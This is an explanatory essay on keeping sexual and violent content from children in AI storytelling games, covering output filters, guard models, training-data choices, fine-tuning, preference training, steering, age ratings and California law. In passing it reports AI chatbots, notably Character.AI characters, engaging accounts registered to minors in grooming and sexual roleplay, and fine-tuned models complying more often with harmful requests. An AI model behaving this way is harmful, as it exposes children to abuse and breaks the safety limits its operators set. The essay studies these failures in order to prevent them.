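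A refusal is the safest choice but also the most annoying. The sample game in *Moderation & Safety* checks what the player types and answers "kill the troll" with "invalid action". AI Dungeon's pop-up for suspected sexual content involving minors is less annoying because players who think the filter has made a mistake can press a button and carry on. The game then sends the story anonymously for review. Latitude's filter had no such button when it first appeared in 2021.

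When the filter rejects a passage, the best response for most stories is to generate another. If the model has made a bandit swear, its next attempt may well have the bandit shout instead, and the player need never know about the first.

### AI Dungeon's present filter

AI Dungeon now relies largely on filtering text after it is generated. In the game's guidebook, Latitude writes that it replaced the old safe mode because players still ran into uncomfortable scenes with it switched on, and admits that it had not protected them well. The game now sends the model's output to Hive, a company that supplies content classifiers, which returns a safety score. Latitude's software compares the score with the threshold for the level the player has chosen. Latitude likens the Safe level, which is the default, to a PG film, Moderate to PG-13 and Mature to R.

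AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* says that the game generates several possible responses to each input. If one fails the check, the software can deliver another, and the player gets a message only if all of them fail.

*Moderation & Safety* gives a different account, in which AI Dungeon's three levels correspond to custom Llama Guard policies. Latitude may have changed systems or used both. AI Dungeon is a good example of how to arrange a filter, but its accuracy can't be judged because Latitude has not published its thresholds or error rates.

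Latitude's privacy promises also limit what it can learn. Hive deletes each text after scoring it and doesn't use it for training. Latitude could see from a log of scores alone that blocks had doubled after an update, but somebody would have to read the passages to find out whether the extra blocks were mistakes.

### How much regeneration helps

Suppose that each passage has a 0.2 chance of failing the filter. With only one candidate per turn, the player would be blocked once every five turns on average. With three candidates whose chances of failing are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or once in 125 turns on average. The chance of finishing a 50-turn session without a block rises from almost zero to about 67%.

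A studio can generate all three candidates at once, which is fast but triples the computation. It can instead generate another candidate only when one fails. This averages 1.24 candidates per turn in this example, but a player whose first candidate fails has to wait.

However, the candidates are not independent, because the model writes all of them from the same context. If the story is in the middle of a sexual scene, they will probably all continue it. Suppose that one turn in five falls in such a scene, where 90% of candidates fail, and that only 2.5% fail elsewhere. The average failure rate is still 0.2, but all three candidates now fail in about 14.6% of turns, 18 times as often as they would if they were independent. Nearly all of those failures come in the sexual scenes. Regeneration therefore works badly once the story has moved into prohibited content, although it handles the occasional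 stray obscenity very well.

Repeated attempts also give the filter more chances to miss unsuitable text. If 90% of the candidates for a scene are unsuitable and the filter catches 90% of those, a single candidate has a 9% chance of being unsuitable and getting through. If the software makes up to three attempts, trying again whenever the filter blocks a candidate, that chance rises to about 22%. The unsuitable passages that get through are also the ones the filter is worst at recognising, like the euphemisms that got past AI Dungeon's safe mode.

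A studio can make a retry more likely to pass the filter by adding an instruction to move to a new scene, switching to a model that writes milder text, or going back a turn or two.

The software must also keep blocked text out of the model's context, including any summaries or stored memories. If it only hides a passage from the player, the model will continue from a scene the player has never seen. Replacing words with asterisks in the context doesn't solve this, because the rest of the sentence still indicates what sort of scene it is.

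Deleting a passage is technically easy. Early AI Dungeon's "revert" command, which took the player back to an earlier point in the story, needed little more than moving a counter back. The player's last action is harder to handle. If it led to the deleted passage and stays in the context, the next attempt is likely to fail too, but if the software removes it, the game ignores what the player did.

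### Delay and streaming

Checking a passage takes little time. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA guard model that took about 33 milliseconds on average to check a text against a custom policy when it handled one request at a time. Asking the model to reason first made it slower and did not consistently make it more accurate. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters and reports accuracy close to that of guards at least 23 times its size, with up to 17 times less delay.

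Most of the delay comes from waiting for a finished passage to check. Many games stream text, displaying it as the model writes it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and a passage has 150, a player who could have started reading almost at once must wait three seconds for the filter to receive the whole passage. Another 33 milliseconds adds only about 1% to that wait.

Delays are worse when a character speaks aloud, because several seconds of silence would make it seem broken. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists the time between the end of the player's turn and the first sound of the reply among the relevant tests for such a character. Software can check the words before it turns them into speech. If it checks one sentence at a time, only the first causes a noticeable delay, because it can check each later sentence while the character is still speaking. Once the character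 has spoken a sentence, however, the game cannot remove it as it could remove text from the screen.

If the game shows text before checking it, the filter may be too late, because a player can be exposed to harmful content as soon as one unsafe token appears (*NExT-Guard*, 2026). *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks every token before releasing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier guard that labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as the model generates it. A game could let controversial text through for adults and block it for children.

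Checking an unfinished passage is harder because the filter has to decide without knowing how the sentence ends. "She slipped off her robe" might lead to a sex scene or to a description of the chain mail she is wearing underneath. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that streaming guards block sensitive but harmless passages and miss some harmful ones because they can't see the text still to come. NExT-Guard criticises the streaming version of Qwen3Guard for depending too much on the meanings of single tokens. If so, it would share one of the main faults of word lists.

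Checking sentence by sentence is a sensible compromise. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next, and releases only text that has passed. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.41%. Players in a long game would find it hard to tolerate a filter that wrongly stopped 7% of passages.

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) attaches a small classifier to the model that writes the text, instead of running a separate guard model. The classifier uses numbers the model has already calculated and doesn't change the text. It slowed generation by about 1% to 2% on a model with 122 billion parameters, whereas running a second large guard alongside a model can raise the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the model alone. On harmless exchanges, PGuard's versions wrongly flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of responses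 on average.

Of the unsafe responses that Alibaba's guard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. The figure excludes unsafe responses that the guard missed. The result is encouraging for chatbots but may not carry over to roleplaying games. The tests consisted mostly of answers to requests, and a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon usually starts straight away, whereas a story may be innocent for three paragraphs and turn explicit in the last line.

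*PGuard* also tests a way to reduce false positives with little extra compute, in which a slower, more thorough guard reviews only the responses that the fast one flags. On one set of harmless requests, the fast guard flagged 0.215% of the responses, and the review cut the blocks to 0.056%. The slower guard cannot catch anything the fast one misses, so the fast one has to be strict. In a game full of fights and seductions, the fast guard would presumably flag far more responses, and the method would save less compute.

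This design gives up one advantage of filtering because it requires access to the model's internals. Only a studio that runs its own model, rather than renting access to one, can use it.

### If the model stays the same

A filter does not make the model less likely to write unsuitable text. Veale calls filters "outer regulators" and restrictions inside the system "inner regulators". Veale argues that "there is no need to take out what was never put in", and so sees promise in training models on carefully selected text.

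The objection is strong. If 20% of a model's passages are unsuitable for children and the filter misses one in ten of them, 2% of all passages are unsuitable and still reach the child, or about one in a session of 50 turns. If only 1% of the model's passages are unsuitable, the same filter lets through one unsuitable passage in every thousand generated. Halving the share of unsuitable passages the model generates therefore protects children as much as halving the filter's miss rate, and it also leads to fewer blocks and retries.

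Supporters of filtering can reply that training doesn't remove the need for a filter. Veale agrees, noting that harmless words can combine into something offensive and that models trained to avoid offensive text can still produce it. François and colleagues argue more broadly that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model.

The case for filtering after generation is strongest for a game with adult players, some of whom are paying partly for sex scenes. A filter can withhold those scenes from a child without taking them away from everyone else. The case is much weaker for a game made only for children, because no player benefits from a model that keeps writing sex scenes, and the filter might miss any one of them.

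## The case for building the restriction into the model

The obvious alternative to filtering out sex scenes is a model that hardly ever writes one.

Players would mainly notice fewer interruptions. A restricted model can steer the story elsewhere before it writes anything a filter would block. If a player's knight follows a barmaid upstairs, the model can put a burglar in the bedroom, and the player sees a plot twist instead of an error message. The game also depends less on a filter catching every euphemism.

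Developers can apply such a restriction at several stages, from selecting the text used in a model's initial training to writing the instructions it receives on every turn. Changes at earlier stages take longer, and fewer companies can make them.

### Removing text before training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from billions of tokens of text. A laboratory that removes sexual and profane text beforehand gives the model less of it to imitate. A game studio can't do this to another company's model, and a laboratory that removes the wrong things has to train the model again. Each model in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had only about a billion parameters and took up to 12 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Commercial models are far larger and take much longer.

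In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how this sort of filtering affects models. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. They filtered the text using Perspective, a classifier that scores text for profanity, obscenity, insults and threats. The strictest threshold removed 39% of the text. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were the worst at recognising it. The strictest filter also lowered average scores on question answering by 2.7%.

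Books were the most profane and sexual source in one of the collections, but they were also among the best written. Leaving them out cut toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering scores by 2.7%, although they made up only about 7% of the text. Longpre and colleagues did not test storytelling, but a model that narrates fantasy probably needs novels more than a model that answers questions does.

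A laboratory could be more selective and remove erotica from the training data while keeping violent war novels. *No Safe Dose* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that in image generators, nudity depends strongly on the training data while hateful content barely does.

It could also rewrite unsuitable text instead of deleting it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using a language model to remove the offensive wording from a passage and keep the information. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 and the one AI Dungeon first used, on text cleaned in this way. The model produced far fewer toxic words and did not fall back on stock phrases, but it wrote shorter passages.

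Removing unsafe text from training data can make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. A model trained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of them. A model trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%, which the researchers attribute to it never having seen unsafe material and so not having learned how to respond to it. Adding unsafe text that another model had rewritten to explain its dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals then lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. The requests covered fraud, hacking and many other harms besides sexual content, so the rates for sexual content in roleplay might be quite different.

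Li and colleagues went further and deliberately added offensive text. They trained models on a clean collection of web pages mixed with posts from 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse, with the posts making up between 0% and 25% of the total. They gave each model 3,000 unfinished texts chosen to draw out toxic endings, and Perspective scored the toxicity of the endings from 0 to 100. The model trained only on clean text averaged 31.2, while the one trained with 10% from 4chan averaged 46.1. After preference training, which is explained below, the clean model still averaged 29.7, but the other fell to 13.0.

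Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model that has rarely seen abuse tends to represent it mixed up with unrelated concepts, so later training cannot easily suppress it without affecting them too. Their model was small, and abuse on 4chan is a different kind of writing from erotica. The result is a good reason for laboratories to test the effect of removing such material from training data before they remove it, but it would be rash to train a children's storytelling model on pornography on this evidence.

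These findings are more compatible than they seem, because the studies tested different situations. Longpre and colleagues, and Li and colleagues before any further training, tested how a model continues a text, as it must when a player innocently mounts a dragon. Clean data helped there. Maini and colleagues tested whether a model agrees to a harmful request, which is more like a player asking for a sex scene, and found that the model needed examples of what to do instead.

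### Screening the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is the first of these methods that a studio can readily use, provided it runs its own model or its supplier offers fine-tuning. Like pretraining, it changes the model's parameters, but it uses far fewer texts, so each one has more effect. Leaving those texts unchecked is therefore risky, as AI Dungeon's contaminated data showed.

Checking the training examples is feasible. The FIREBALL models were trained on 20,000 short examples, and one person spending ten seconds on each could read that many in about 56 hours. Training usually takes hours or days, and testing the new model can easily take longer.

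However, fine-tuning can weaken restrictions that the laboratory has already trained into a model, even when the texts are clean. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) tested 95 models, each fine-tuned to play a particular character. Their average roleplaying score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, but their score for handling harmful requests safely fell from 98.5 to 74.8. The risk varied with the character's traits.

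Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the texts have nothing to do with villains or violence. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary safety-trained models on school mathematics problems, the models complied with harmful requests nearly four times as often as before. Models whose pretraining had included the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons got only slightly worse. A studio that fine-tunes a safe model on clean fantasy stories should therefore test it again for sexual content before giving it to children.

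A model fine-tuned entirely for young readers can still produce unsuitable text. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on stories for pupils aged roughly five to eight. Some of the models' stories still contained insults or mocked people's bodies, and the paper recommends adding an automatic filter and adult supervision.

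### Training on preferred and rejected replies

Ordinary fine-tuning uses examples of what to write, while preference training also uses examples of what to avoid. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same prompt, marks the better one in each pair, and adjusts the model to make that reply more likely relative to the other. In the knight's story, the preferred reply might be the one with the burglar, and the rejected reply might be an undressing scene.

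A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let r⁺ be the model's current probability of writing the preferred reply divided by its probability before training, and let r⁻ be the same ratio for the rejected reply. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β(log r⁺ − log r⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the burglar and halves that of the undressing scene, the difference between the logarithms is log 4. With β set to 1, σ is then 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. The developer chooses β, which controls how far the model moves from its old behaviour.

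What the model learns depends on which replies the developer prefers. If the preferred replies are all refusals, the model will learn to interrupt the story just as a filter does. *SHARD* (2026) presents training that teaches a model to reframe a request instead of refusing it. Under its rules for explicit content, the reply to a request with a literary purpose should keep that purpose and replace graphic sexual detail with neutral language.

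When a sexualised character seems to be under age, the same rules offer a choice between making the character clearly adult and leaving out the sexual element. Only the second suits a game in progress. If the story established three turns ago that a squire is fourteen, it would be grotesque to declare him an adult so that the scene can continue.

Laboratories do this kind of training before releasing a model. A studio with an open model can do it too, but it has to collect the pairs first, which usually takes longer than the training. General-purpose pairs may not help much. Preference training took Li and colleagues' clean model only from 31.2 to 29.7, using a broad collection of preferences about answers with no particular focus on toxic text.

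### Steering during generation

Steering leaves the model's parameters alone and changes its calculations while it writes. At each token, the model turns the context into long lists of numbers called activations. A developer can compare the activations for two sets of texts, such as romantic scenes and adventure scenes, and find a direction that separates them. The software then pushes the activations along it:

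h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original list of activations, d is the direction and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the text towards adventure and a negative one towards romance. Haider (2026) points out in *GAPS* that this method takes far less compute than retraining a model for every new restriction.

It can also be very quick to set up. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns to choose α at each token from the activations. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this learning took an average of 218 seconds, compared with almost three hours to find a good fixed value by trial and error. To steer models towards refusing unsafe requests, the researchers used 180 labelled prompts and ten sample replies. The steered models behaved as intended in about 95% of tests, whether α was fixed or varied. Redirecting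 a story is harder than refusing, and varying α worked better than fixing it on several of the study's more complex tasks, such as translation.

Steering requires access to the model's activations, so the studio has to run the model itself. It can then turn steering on for a child's story and off for an adult's without keeping two models.

The main danger is steering too strongly. When Li and colleagues steered their clean model strongly away from toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 31.2 to 13.3, but it also became worse at predicting ordinary writing. The probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 24% on average, calculated from the change in its prediction error. Weak steering lowered that probability by only about 3% but left the toxicity score at 24.8. Haider's remedy is to adjust only the parts of the activations that currently look more like unwanted content than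 wanted content. In a game, that should leave the description of a dragon unchanged unless the scene turns sexual.

Another method uses pretraining to prepare the model for later steering. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker throughout the unsafe passages in their training data. While the model writes, the software compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, and chooses among the rest. Together with the other changes to the data, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during fine-tuning. They measured both rates after the mathematics training that had undone much of the ordinary models' restraint.

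*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about sexual text. It describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model that builds each prediction from a few of 16,384 learned patterns, called prototypes, plus a remainder that the prototypes don't explain. One prototype, for instance, favours words like "purpose" and "belonging" after phrases such as "a sense of". The researchers found 86 prototypes that favoured sexual words. During generation, the software subtracted five times each one's contribution, so a prototype that had made a word more likely now made it less likely, with an effect four times as strong.

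They generated 50,000 passages with this suppression and 50,000 without it, and another language model rated them. On a scale from 0 to 2, average sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154. Quality, rated on a similar scale, barely changed, from 1.010 to 1.003. In the 555 pairs where the original passage had the maximum score for sexual content, the average fell from 2 to 0.144.

These results are impressive for a method that requires no retraining, but they are less dramatic than they sound. If the ratings were whole numbers, about 65% of the original passages scored 1 and only about 1% scored 2, so the drop in the average mostly reflects mild material. Some of the 555 worst passages would probably have been milder on a second attempt even without suppression. The researchers picked the prototypes by keyword, which might miss patterns behind a scene written in euphemisms. The writing was middling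 even before suppression, so the test can't show whether the method would spoil good prose. A studio also can't apply the method to an ordinary model, because it relies on prototypes that this model learned during pretraining.

### Standing instructions

A studio can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, even if it rents its model. How well the prompt works depends on how well the model was trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues' clean model had little such training, and telling it to avoid toxic content lowered its toxicity score only from 31.2 to 31.0. Current commercial models follow instructions far better.

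### One model for children and adults

Supporters of filtering point out that a narrator trained for children is a poor one for adults. The studio could keep a second model, but it would have to test and update both, and two may not be enough if teenagers and players in other countries need different rules.

Configurable training is the best answer to this objection. The developer trains the model to obey whichever rules appear in the system prompt, rather than one fixed set. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) calls these rules a safety config. One of its examples, written for a game developer, allows cursing, threats, blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. The studio writes the config, the model provider reviews it, and players cannot edit it.

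To train such a model, the researchers took about 40,000 prompts from existing collections of safe and risky requests and sorted the risks into eight categories. They paired each prompt with four configs, some allowing the request and others forbidding it. They then generated several replies to each combination, and a language model judged which risks each reply contained and whether it fulfilled the request.

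The researchers then gave each reply an error score, with a large penalty for a forbidden risk, a medium one for failing to answer, and a small one for a permitted risk. They built 122,000 pairs, each matching a preferred reply that contained nothing forbidden with a reply that had a higher error score. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies and then applied DPO.

The test measured helpfulness and obedience together. Each reply received a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and a score f of 1 if it obeyed the config or −1 if it didn't. The model's overall score was the average of h × f, so a refusal scored zero and a helpful reply that broke the rules scored below zero. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.182 when it only received the config as an instruction and 0.408 after the training.

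Most of the gain came from the model answering more often. Helpful replies that followed the rules rose from 23.7% to 52.0% of all replies, but helpful replies that broke the rules also rose, from 2.0% to 5.2%. The DPO stage was essential, since after fine-tuning alone 17.2% of replies were helpful but broke the rules.

Zhang and colleagues left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training to test how the model handled configs about unfamiliar risks. On those configs, the share of helpful replies that broke the rules rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. This is discouraging for a children's game, but most of the prompts came from collections designed to provoke bad answers, which ordinary players would do less often. A studio would also presumably include sexual content in its own training. Filtering still helped. When the researchers had the model check its own replies and replace bad ones with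 refusals, the figure fell to 4.0%.

People also rated the model on 200 prompts with longer, more realistic configs, including the game developer's. They judged that 77% of the replies were helpful and followed the rules, while 8% were helpful but broke them. The model had most trouble with requests that the rules only partly allowed. These are common in roleplaying games, where a player may describe both a fight and a seduction in one sentence.

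These models date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less from special training because they already follow detailed instructions better. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, training a model to score other models' replies against a config. It reached an F1 score of 94.6% on Zhang and colleagues' realistic configs, but that score measures how well it judges replies and is weak evidence of how well a storyteller trained with it would behave. Models trained with its scores balanced helpfulness and safety better than those trained with existing methods.

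A simpler approach is to train one model with a few fixed modes. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which a special token switches a model between constructive answers, refusals and unfiltered answers. The paper's own system makes the model reason about categories of risk and choose a response for each. A few fixed modes might suit a game with three age ratings, but they could not express a rule that allows blood and forbids severed limbs.

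### A tavern brawl under two instructions

Suppose a player types "I hit the mercenary with my tankard". The game could take its all-ages instruction from the rules for children's stories in *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), which forbid profanity, blood, and sexual or romantic content, and allow only cartoonish violence. For adults, it could use the game developer's config from Zhang and colleagues.

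Under the all-ages instruction, the model might write: "The tankard bounces off the mercenary's helmet with a loud bong. He spins around twice and sits down in a bowl of soup." Under the adult instruction, the same model might write: "The tankard splits the mercenary's eyebrow. 'You'll bleed for that, you bastard,' he says, and wipes his eye with a red hand."

The parameters are identical in both cases. After "The tankard", the all-ages instruction makes "bounces" more likely and "splits" less likely.

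Training with Zhang and colleagues' error scores could produce this difference. In this example, the penalty is 3 for a forbidden risk, 1 for failing to answer and 0.1 for a permitted risk. These numbers are invented, but they keep the researchers' order. The example also assumes that the judge doesn't count cartoonish fighting as violence.

| Reply | Error under the all-ages instruction | Error under the adult instruction |
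|---|---|---|
| Cartoonish brawl | 0 | 0 |
| Bloody brawl | 3 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

A refusal ranks above the bloody brawl for a child and below it for an adult, so the model learns from the same two replies to do opposite things under different instructions. But the cartoonish brawl has the lowest error in both columns, so training on these scores would teach the model that it may describe blood to adults but should prefer not to. A studio making a grim fantasy game would have to change the scoring so that a bloody reply has the lowest error when the scene calls for one.

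The wording of the instructions needs just as much care. The children's rules in *Reasoning over Boundaries* forbid threatening or insulting any individual, so the mercenary couldn't shout "You'll be sorry!" They also require any mention of alcohol to come with a clear statement that it is not for children, which would be out of place in a brawl scene. The studio could limit the first rule to serious abuse and avoid triggering the second by having the tavern serve ginger beer.

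A model trained to follow configurable restrictions can make that sort of substitution by itself. Zhang and colleagues asked for a story about someone opening a bar, under a config that forbade alcoholic drinks for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. A comparison model given only instructions and examples wrote about cold beer and wine. The trained model wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

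The next turn of the brawl might be harder to handle. After winning, the player types "I kiss the innkeeper". Under the all-ages instruction, the innkeeper can deflect by handing the player a mop for the soup on the floor. The only guidance in the adult config is that the company permits certain levels of sexual content depending on the game and its audience. A human writer could ask a manager how far the scene may go, but the model will have to guess unless the studio specifies the limit.

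Changing the model's content instructions halfway through a story is risky. If an adult plays for an hour and then hands the game to a child, the adult's story is still in the context, so the software should start a new story when it changes the instructions. It also needs a way to detect that a child has taken over, because the model can't reliably infer this from what the player types.

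## The case for separating players by age

A configurable model can write a milder fight scene for a child than for an adult, but only if the developer knows the player's age. Some people therefore think developers should find out players' ages first, and then either give children a different product or keep them out.

Supporters of separating players by age argue that no single standard suits everyone. Rules mild enough for a ten-year-old would prevent an adult from playing a murder mystery with a realistic description of the body, while rules that suit the adult would let the ten-year-old see the same description. A compromise would probably annoy both. Supporters compare this to cinemas, which nobody expects to show only films suitable for every age.

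In a separate product for children, a developer can also switch off a character's memory, limit the length of a session or leave out romance plots. These measures matter because a child can become attached to a character over weeks of messages that would each pass a filter.

Age checks also reduce the harm done by a filter's mistakes. Suppose 10,000 children try to play a game for adults, and each child who gets in would see one unsuitable passage a month despite the filter. An age check that stops 90% of them would cut the unsuitable passages children see from 10,000 a month to 1,000. The reduction comes from keeping 9,000 children out of the game, which is acceptable if the game was never meant for them.

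### Age ratings and text that nobody has read

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) rates games in North America, from E for everyone to AO for adults only. PEGI, its counterpart in most of Europe, labels them 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. For a boxed game, the publisher sends the ESRB a description of the content and a video that includes the most extreme scenes, and raters watch the video.

Because stores release so many downloadable games, many stores use a shared questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). The developer answers questions about violence, sex, language and other matters once, and software turns the answers into a rating for each region. The same game can get different age ratings in different regions because local standards differ.

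Both methods depend on the developer knowing what is in the game. The developer of a scripted game can search the script for swear words. If a model writes the dialogue, the developer may only be able to say that the game doesn't usually contain strong language.

Rating boards had a similar problem with online chat. The ESRB adds a notice that users interact, but doesn't rate what players say to one another. That is reasonable for strangers' remarks, but it would be hard to justify for a character that the developer created and sells.

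A developer could instead generate a large sample of passages and count the unsuitable ones. If 3,000 independent passages contain none, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But a game that generates a million passages a day could still produce nearly 1,000 unsuitable ones. The developer would also have to repeat the test after changing the model, and include players who try to provoke unsuitable passages.

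### What the stores require

In January 2024, Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, introduced separate rules for content that AI generates during play. Developers must describe the guardrails that stop their models from producing illegal content, and players can report such content while playing. Valve also said at the time that it would not release games in which AI generates adults-only sexual content live, although Steam sells games with pre-made sexual content.

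Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Apple uses its own questionnaire to rate apps, and since 2025 the ratings have been 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+. It tells developers to include AI assistants and chatbots when they state how often sensitive content appears. Both companies prohibit pornographic apps, whatever the rating.

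Even with an adult rating, a studio that wants to offer explicit sex scenes may have to do so on its own website, where it can't rely on the phone's app store to keep children away.

### Ratings for AI Dungeon's scenarios

AI Dungeon applies age ratings to the scenarios that players publish for others to start stories from. A tool suggests a rating and the creator sets it, but Latitude, the game's developer, can change and lock it. Latitude compares three of its four ratings with those for games and films.

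| AI Dungeon rating | Comparable ratings | Language | Romance and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | ESRB E10+, PEGI 7, film PG | Playground insults, no profanity | Innocent crushes, a fairy-tale kiss |
| Teen | ESRB T, PEGI 12, film PG-13 | Moderate cursing, one use of strong language | Flirting and dating |
| Mature | ESRB M, PEGI 18, film R | Repeated strong language | Sexual tension, brief sexual content |
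| Unrated | None given | Extremely graphic sexual language | Consensual sex as the main subject |

The equivalents are approximate. The ESRB's M rating is for players aged 17 and over, for instance, and AI Dungeon has no equivalent of PEGI's 16 rating.

Some words automatically set a minimum rating. Any mention of a succubus, a seductive demon from folklore, makes a scenario at least Mature, even if the hero only wants to banish it. If a scenario offers a choice of openings, it gets the highest rating among them. These rules are crude, but creators can predict the rating and moderators can check it.

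The ratings don't limit what happens during play. A player could start a scenario rated Everyone, about two knights at a tournament, and turn it into a massacre if their safety setting allows it. Private and unlisted scenarios don't need a rating.

People can read a story's opening in advance and leave the rest to the filter, which is a sensible division of labour. But a parent who sees the rating "Everyone" may reasonably assume that it describes the whole story.

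### Character.AI

Character.AI is a character-chat service rather than a game, but many people have used it for roleplay. Users describe a character, talk to it and can publish it for others. Some characters narrate text adventures. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the service was very popular with children from the start and that the company claimed it was safe for users aged 13 and over.

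In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intimate conversations with Character.AI's characters. Garcia argued that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so her claim never went to trial.

Character.AI gave users under 18 a separate model before it excluded them. The model, introduced in December 2024, was more cautious about violence and sex, and came with filters on what these users typed and what the characters replied. Some users complained that the characters had become too restrictive and lost their personality.

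The separate model did not keep sexual roleplay away from minors' accounts. In September 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported on 50 hours of conversations in which adult researchers used accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296. The researchers were looking for harmful interactions, so an ordinary teenager would probably have had fewer. But teenagers go looking for them too, and a service for 13-year-olds should be able to handle that.

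Testers posing as minors also found that the filter could remove a message while the character continued the roleplay, perhaps because the software left the blocked text in the model's context.

In October 2025 the company announced that it would exclude under-18s from open-ended chat, and the ban took effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos and images.

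Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). Investors had valued the company at more than a billion dollars in 2023. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and attributed its failure to development costs. In its bankruptcy filing, the company also blamed possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) notes several lawsuits from families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves.

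The case suggests that a separate model can fail when a company adds it late to a service built around intimate conversation. Nothing in these explanations shows that excluding teenagers ruined the business. The company may have lost users by excluding them, but no published figures separate that loss from its other troubles, and the lawsuits came from the years when it let teenagers in.

OpenAI has tried to keep its teenage users. In January 2026 it began to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belonged to under-18s, using signals such as the account's age and the times of day it was active. It placed extra restrictions on graphic violence and on sexual, romantic or violent roleplay in those accounts. Adults whom the system mistook for teenagers could prove their age with a selfie. In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. Limiting violent roleplay takes little away from a general chatbot,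 but a fantasy game couldn't adopt the same limits.

### The law in California

California was among the first states to regulate AI characters that form relationships with users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The system doesn't have to be marketed as a companion, so a squire in a roleplaying game who remembers the player's troubles from one week to the next might qualify.

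The act exempts a bot that is a feature of a video game if its replies relate to the game and it can neither discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct nor keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads this as covering non-player characters that cannot hold such conversations.

A blacksmith who discusses only swords is clearly exempt, but a knight who grieves for his dead brother is harder to classify, because his grief is both part of the plot and a matter of mental health. The exemption depends on what the character can discuss, so a studio that relies on it has to restrict the character for adults as well as children. The act doesn't specify whether a filter is enough or the model itself must be unable to discuss the excluded topics. Neither approach works perfectly, so a strict reading of "cannot" would exempt very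 few language models.

Losing the exemption has little effect on sexual text. For a user known to be a minor, the act requires reasonable measures against visual material of sexually explicit conduct and against statements telling the minor to engage in it. A written sex scene between two characters falls into neither category, so a game could lose its exemption because its characters can discuss sex and still have no specific duty under the act to keep written sex scenes from a 14-year-old.

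Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter act on 10 September 2026, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the act, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The act, reproduced in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), keeps the earlier definition of a companion chatbot and therefore the exemption for games.

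From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from engaging in obscene matter with them or simulating romantic interest in them. California's definition of obscenity includes written descriptions, but only if the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary or other value. A sex scene in a long and otherwise respectable fantasy story might not meet that definition.

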